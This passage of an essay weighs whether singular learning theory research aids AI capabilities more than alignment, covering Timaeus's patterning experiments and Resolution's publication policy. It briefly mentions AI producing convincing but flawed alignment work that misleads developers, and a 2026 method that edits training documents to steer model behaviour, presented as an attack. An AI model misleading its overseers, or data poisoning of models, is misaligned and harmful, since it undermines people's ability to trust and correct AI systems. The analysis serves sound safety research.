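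His example is a network that learns to reproduce a matrix as the product of two others. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions. SLT predicts well when some of these values are zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real weight matrices, the values, ordered from largest to smallest, shrink gradually, roughly in proportion to their position raised to a power between −0.3 and −0.5. At −0.4, the thousandth value is still about 6 percent of the first, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat values as zero. Vaintrob finds that SLT's prediction then fails badly, even for how the free energy changes with the amount of data.

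A researcher who works on SLT answered a similar objection in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 LessWrong post. The researcher wrote that physicists use approximations of this kind all the time and that only experiments can show where they hold. The critic offered a testable guess that networks start to generalize correctly with fewer examples than it takes for the terms SLT's formula keeps to dominate the ones it neglects.

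SLT has passed some experimental tests. In another LessWrong exchange, a skeptic agreed that experiments had shown the theory could make correct predictions, but not that it was useful. The skeptic thought almost any test for large changes in a network would have detected those reported in small language models, and asked whether SLT had predicted anything subtler. SLT's defender pointed to a 2023 prediction that training would include stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the model becomes simpler by SLT's measure. Researchers had since found one such stage in small language models and two in transformers trained on linear regression. The skeptic would be impressed if SLT made researchers notably better at predicting how models behave. That seems a fair standard, and the defender admitted there was no proof yet.

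These doubts lower both the expected harm and the expected benefit of SLT. If p is the chance that the research ever produces a working theory, the earlier sum becomes p(aB − cH). With p = 0.1, the optimist's +0.4 shrinks to +0.04 and the pessimist's −0.2 to −0.02, so neither changes sign. But the optimist has to ask whether the same researchers could do more good working on something else.

Partial success might not help capabilities and alignment equally. Vaintrob praises experiments by Timaeus, a research organization built around SLT, and argues that its measurements can be informative even where SLT's theorems don't apply. Such measurements may have good and bad uses long before anyone has a full theory.

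Another commenter thought SLT would become *the* theory for understanding deep learning if someone could link ideal Bayesian learning to a practical method such as SGD and explain what sets neural networks apart from other singular models. Alignment researchers need both results to apply SLT to real systems with any confidence. But explaining SGD could also help people design optimizers, and explaining what is special about neural networks could help them design architectures. If SLT does produce a sudden jump in capabilities, it will probably come from one of these results, so researchers should be most careful about what they publish on them.

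### Have capabilities needed theory since 2024?

Murfet's claim that capabilities need almost no theory is easier to check now than when he made it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, instead describes progress as "dominated by scale". They may disagree partly because outsiders have to estimate how much computation developers use. Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have usually been too high.

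Algorithmic progress does not have to come from theory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a huge gain to the transformer, which came from engineering and replaced an older type of network in 2017 and 2018. It also discusses the 2022 correction to the scaling laws, which came from measuring many training runs. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues were optimistic about theory but still saw little of it in everyday practice.

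The best counterexample is the method for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* describes it as perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory and says some would call it the only one. In the comments, the post's author agreed that the method by itself is not relevant to safety. This is only one case, but it should worry anyone who expects theory to help alignment first.

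Nobody outside the leading companies can say how much of their recent progress began with theory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how closely they guard such information. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

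Public evidence still supports Murfet's view on this point. Models have improved enormously without anything like a complete theory of how they learn, so c should be low. But if ideas now contribute more than computation, as Kaplan believes, a good idea is worth more to a developer than it used to be. That raises H, the harm if SLT supplies one.

It is harder to judge whether alignment needs theory. Kaplan cites uncertainty about alignment as a reason not to let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. The problem is clearly unsolved, but solving it may not require theory. Filan suggested that many people who are optimistic about current methods think the training data already contains what is needed for alignment, and developers only have to find a way to use it. If they are right, a is lower than Murfet supposes.

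Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross one until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Under such a limit, a theory that lowered the loss would give developers less of an advantage, and one that helped them understand models would let them pass the limit sooner. But Kaplan points out that this loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. A theory that improved that stage could make models much stronger without changing the loss.

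### When AI can do the mathematics

Murfet turned from pure mathematics to alignment partly because he thought AI systems might soon do a mathematician's work "for $.05 of electricity and in 20 seconds", as he put it in the interview. AI can now do research mathematics, so a gap in SLT that would once have taken a few specialists years to close may take much less time, and the people closing it need not be specialists.

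This weakens the case for holding back, because a safety researcher who declines to work out the missing theory delays it very little if a developer can ask its own models to do it. It also weakens Murfet's reason for accepting the risk, because alignment no longer depends so heavily on a handful of mathematicians choosing to work on it. Those researchers can still influence which questions they ask AI systems to work on, and how soon.

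Proofs alone won't settle the disputes over SLT, since Vaintrob's objection and the replies to it depend partly on how real networks behave. Checking that takes large models and a lot of computation, and the leading developers have the most of both. Progress on capabilities is also easier to measure. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a developer can try an AI-generated idea for a better optimizer on a small model and quickly see whether the loss falls. Safety researchers have no comparably quick test of whether a model will stay honest in new situations.

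## Timaeus: tools for choosing training data, and how it handled the risk

Timaeus is a nonprofit that Hoogland, Murfet and others set up in 2023 to apply SLT to alignment. Hoogland argued in 2025 that alignment and capabilities work differ mainly in their training data. If so, a tool that predicts what a dataset will teach a model is useful to everyone who trains models. Hoogland wants to learn how patterns in data produce structure in a network, then work backwards from the desired structure to the data. He conceded that success would not guarantee safety alone and would leave other areas of safety research with more risk to handle.

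### Do the two fields want the same thing?

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thinks this kind of overlap may be a reason for safety researchers to do more such work. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, written in early 2025, Demski worries about AI that is better at sounding right than at being right. Developers will probably use AI to help solve alignment. If it gives them a convincing but flawed solution, they may build a far more powerful AI, believing it is safe. Safety researchers and developers both want models that can identify the limits of their knowledge and correct their own mistakes, so Demski suggests that safety researchers consider working on these improvements and publishing them.

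A commenter objected that AI which produces convincing nonsense is just weak AI, and that fixing this is the main step still needed to build dangerous systems. Demski's plan might work if a method brought the abilities useful for safety forward by three days for every day it brought the dangerous ones forward, but the commenter thought the ratio was about one to one. At that ratio, everything happens sooner and safety researchers get no extra time to use the better tools.

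Demski agreed that the work would speed up capabilities but did not think a single ratio captured what matters. Current methods produce models that do well on whatever developers can test quickly but fail abruptly slightly beyond that, and people may not notice the failures for months. A model whose performance declined gradually beyond that range would mislead people less, even if it arrived earlier. But this only helps if developers take it seriously when a model's output indicates that it can't determine whether the next step is safe. Demski accepted that if developers would go ahead anyway, sharing almost any insight useful for capabilities is a bad idea.

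Demski's main example, plausible but false proofs, quickly became outdated once AI could do research mathematics. This supports the commenter's view that developers will fix such failures without help. But a computer can check a proof, and Demski's deeper worry is about long-term effects that nobody can check quickly.

### How patterning works

Timaeus's most direct attempt to choose data for a purpose is a method called patterning. George Wang and Murfet introduced it in the January 2026 paper *Patterning* as the reverse of interpretability.

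Wang and Murfet start with observables, which are numbers, computed from a network's weights, that reflect its structure. One example is how much the loss rises when the weights of a single attention head vary while all the others stay fixed. They average each observable over many weight settings close to the trained ones, in keeping with SLT's Bayesian view of learning.

A susceptibility measures how much this average would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Researchers can estimate it without retraining the network. For each nearby weight setting they record the observable φ, the loss ℓ on the example and the average loss L on all the data, and then compute

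χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

Giving an example more weight lowers the probability of settings that predict it badly. If those settings tend to have a high φ, the average φ falls, which explains the minus sign.

With several observables and many examples, the susceptibilities form a matrix, also written χ. A small change dh in the weights of the examples changes the observables by dμ = χ dh. Patterning solves this for the data:

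dh = χ† dμ.

Wang and Murfet call this the fundamental equation. Here χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ, and multiplying by it acts like dividing by χ. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many reweightings would produce the desired change, and the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest one.

Suppose there are two structures and two kinds of data:

| | Response to more of data A | Response to more of data B |
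|---|---|---|
| **Structure 1** | 2 | 0 |
| **Structure 2** | 1 | 1 |

A researcher wants to strengthen structure 1 by 0.2 and leave structure 2 alone, so dμ = (0.2, 0). Only data A affects structure 1, and raising its weight by 0.1 strengthens structure 1 by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. This would also strengthen structure 2 by 0.1, so the researcher lowers the weight of data B by 0.1 to cancel the side effect. The change in data weights is therefore dh = (0.1, −0.1).

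### Making a circuit form earlier

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers and 16 attention heads. They measured how each token in a sample of the training data affected every head, and used the results to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, which were mostly repetitions of earlier text. They then multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each weighting.

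The circuit barely formed at a weight of 0. At weights of 2 and 4, it formed earlier than normal and ended up stronger. Models trained at the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained at a weight of 4 often had three.

Pushing the network to learn this circuit sooner made it a slightly worse predictor overall. When Wang and Murfet compared one model from each group on ordinary text, the model with unmodified weights had the lowest loss. So learning it sooner was not a capability gain here, even though developers care about what the circuit does, as the design of H3 showed.

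Measuring the susceptibilities also took roughly 500 times as much computation as training the model. It required 7.7 billion forward passes, in each of which the network processes one sample, while training took the equivalent of about 15 million. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for efficient training grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the computation needed to measure a fixed set of examples grows only in proportion to that number. But larger models also train on more data, so a developer who wanted a measured weight for every token would lose that advantage. Wang and Murfet therefore suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities.

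### Choosing between two algorithms

Their other main experiment is closer to the alignment problem. Small transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of each parenthesis in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting each kind of parenthesis. The omitted strings show which method it learned, because only a model that counts accepts them.

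Wang and Murfet measured how each of 1,024 training examples affected the LLC of each solution. They then added more examples of the kinds that favored one solution over the other and trained 100 new models on each dataset. Models trained on the original data got an average of 31 percent of the omitted strings right. Adding strings that were nearly nested cut the average to 0.4 percent, and all 100 models learned to count. Adding strings with nearly equal counts instead raised the average to 49.7 percent.

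Moving models toward the nesting rule is a small-scale alignment gain, but removing the rule was much easier than producing it. To encourage nesting, Wang and Murfet designed data to make counting more complex. The data did encourage nesting, but by making both solutions simpler, nesting more than counting. They suspect that the change was too large for equations that assume tiny changes.

### A reward model that likes long answers

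Eight months later, in *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and they tend to favor long, heavily formatted answers even when these are wrong. A chatbot trained on such scores learns to impress, which is a mild case of what worries Demski.

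The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and 74,508 preference pairs. Their observables were the model's losses on three parts of a benchmark. In the easy part, the correct answer is the longer or more formatted one. In the hard part, the wrong answer is, and in the normal part the two match in style. The researchers asked for a higher loss on the easy part and a lower one on the hard part, then retrained the model on the reweighted pairs. They also tried a finer target that treated five subject areas separately, which made 15 losses. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over five training runs:

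| | Unmodified data | 3-loss target | 15-loss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The normal row is the most informative about capabilities because style gives no clue to the correct answer there. In that row, the reweighted models recognize the correct answer about as well as the original. Patterning changed what the model relied on, with little effect on how well it could judge. The finer target produced a small overall gain but a larger loss on the separate benchmark. That benchmark is not a fully independent test, because Wang and colleagues had looked at it while choosing their settings.

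As a side effect, the 3-loss target lowered accuracy from 96.3 to 52.2 percent on easy questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Because every pair had its own weight, the researchers could look for the cause. They found that the method had greatly reduced the weight of 2,112 pairs in which people had preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. Restoring their normal weight reversed about two-thirds of the drop. The ability to trace a failure to particular data is probably the method's clearest safety benefit so far.

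Other developers have scored much higher with more data. Wang and colleagues list a reward model of similar size, trained from a set of 40 million preference pairs, that averages 96 percent on the same benchmark. A rival method that adjusts the model as it runs, without retraining, improved accuracy on the hard part by up to 13.2 points, compared with 14.2 for patterning. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 AI chips, and each new target requires another training run.

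The amount of computation matters less if developers can reuse the results. The data weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on the hard part by 16 points in a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family and by 13.6 points in one with 27 billion, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model of a different design. A company could therefore compute the weights on a small model and use them to train a large one, much as companies already do with learning rates. Nobody has yet shown this for a frontier model, or trained a chatbot with the improved reward model to see whether its answers get better.

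Patterning also has competitors. Influence functions, an older way to estimate how each training example affects a model, already work on large language models, and other researchers have used them to select pretraining data. In February 2026, a month after *Patterning*, another group ran influence functions in reverse to find small edits to training documents that would make a model behave in a chosen way, and presented the method as an attack. This suggests that the basic idea of working back from behavior to data would have appeared without Timaeus, so its work makes less difference, for good or ill. Timaeus adds the link to internal structure, which is still unproven in large models.

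### Other tools and their users

The LLC has a possible commercial use in compression. Developers make models cheaper to run by rounding their weights to a limited number of values. In a solution with a low LLC, the weights can change more without raising the loss much, so rounding should do less harm. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over much of training, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC, and a linear fit explained about 98 percent of the variation.

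Developers could use a good measure of compressibility to judge when further compression is hopeless. But Urdshals and colleagues did not produce a smaller model or a better way to make one, and a loss increase of 0.5 is more than most developers would accept. It is equivalent to having 65 percent more equally likely next tokens to choose from. For safety researchers, the result is mainly useful as a check that LLC estimates are meaningful in models this large. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the work.

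*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of searching for prompts that bring out a specified behavior. The method could help testers find hidden dangers or help users get more out of a model. So far it has been tried only on small transformers trained on artificial tasks.

People outside Timaeus have begun to use these ideas. Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, for instance, used SLT to study Pythia-1B. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) also extends susceptibilities beyond language to physics. This uptake shows that researchers find the tools interesting, but it is not evidence of a capability gain, since Ji's group studied an existing model and did not train a better one.

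### What Timaeus promised about the risk

The founders raised the risk before Timaeus existed. In a 2023 proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, they asked for money for six months of work on developmental interpretability. They wrote that the work could accidentally speed up capabilities and declined to explain how. They considered the risk "quite low for the next year" but were less confident about the longer term, so they included a fellowship to study the risk and promised a confidential assessment of it.

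Timaeus's short-term forecast looks right, since patterning was not applied to a practical problem until 2026. It was too optimistic about the benefits, expecting concrete new alignment techniques within two years. It also told donors that the agenda and its impact would not exist without Timaeus. If that was true, Timaeus is also responsible for any help the agenda gives to capabilities.

When Timaeus launched later in 2023, it said it was seeking advice from other alignment researchers and would have institutional arrangements for handling the risk by the end of its first research sprint. It also discussed the risk of drawing more scientists into the field, and argued that scientists were becoming interested in AI risk anyway, so outreach would mainly affect when they started and what they worked on. That is plausible for scientists already worried about AI, but less convincing for mathematicians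 who would never have worked on neural networks if SLT had not interested them.

A commenter asked whether Timaeus would consider not publishing by default, since interpretability might lead to dangerous systems before anyone understood how to control them. The team replied that this was already its policy. It decided project by project and did not think its current projects posed a significant risk.

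Outsiders have little to judge these promises by. The assessment was supposed to be confidential, so a lack of public information about it would not mean it was never done. Confidentiality makes sense if the assessment lists ways to build stronger models, but Timaeus could have said who carried it out and whether it changed any decision without revealing those methods.

### Resolution and the dual-use review

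In 2026, Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute formed a larger nonprofit, Resolution, initially called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times more if its plans for automated research succeed.

Timaeus's founders expect SLT to supply "the knobs", meaning when and how to intervene in training. They expect the settings to come from other work, such as research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers with other goals could use the same interventions.

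Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly by default, "subject to dual-use review". This is a change from 2023, when Timaeus did not publish by default. The founding announcement gives no details about who does the review, what would count as too risky or whether reviewers can block a paper. A good argument for openness is that Resolution wants to work with other safety groups, and they can't build on results they haven't seen. Openness also fits Murfet's view that some risk is worth taking.

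Automation will make the review harder. If AI systems produce many more results, reviewers will have less time for each, and a theorem that looks harmless may provide the last step needed to build a better optimizer. Resolution could use AI to help with the review, but its founders warn that AI mistakes in work that depends on research judgment can be very hard to catch.

They also want to collect data on how expert researchers choose theorems and experiments, so that AI models can learn to choose better. They hope to work with AI companies to make models better at alignment research. A model that learned good research judgment this way could probably use much of it to choose capabilities experiments too. That might matter more than anything SLT reveals about training. To catch this risk, a review would have to cover the datasets, the software and whatever Resolution shares with the companies,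 as well as the papers.
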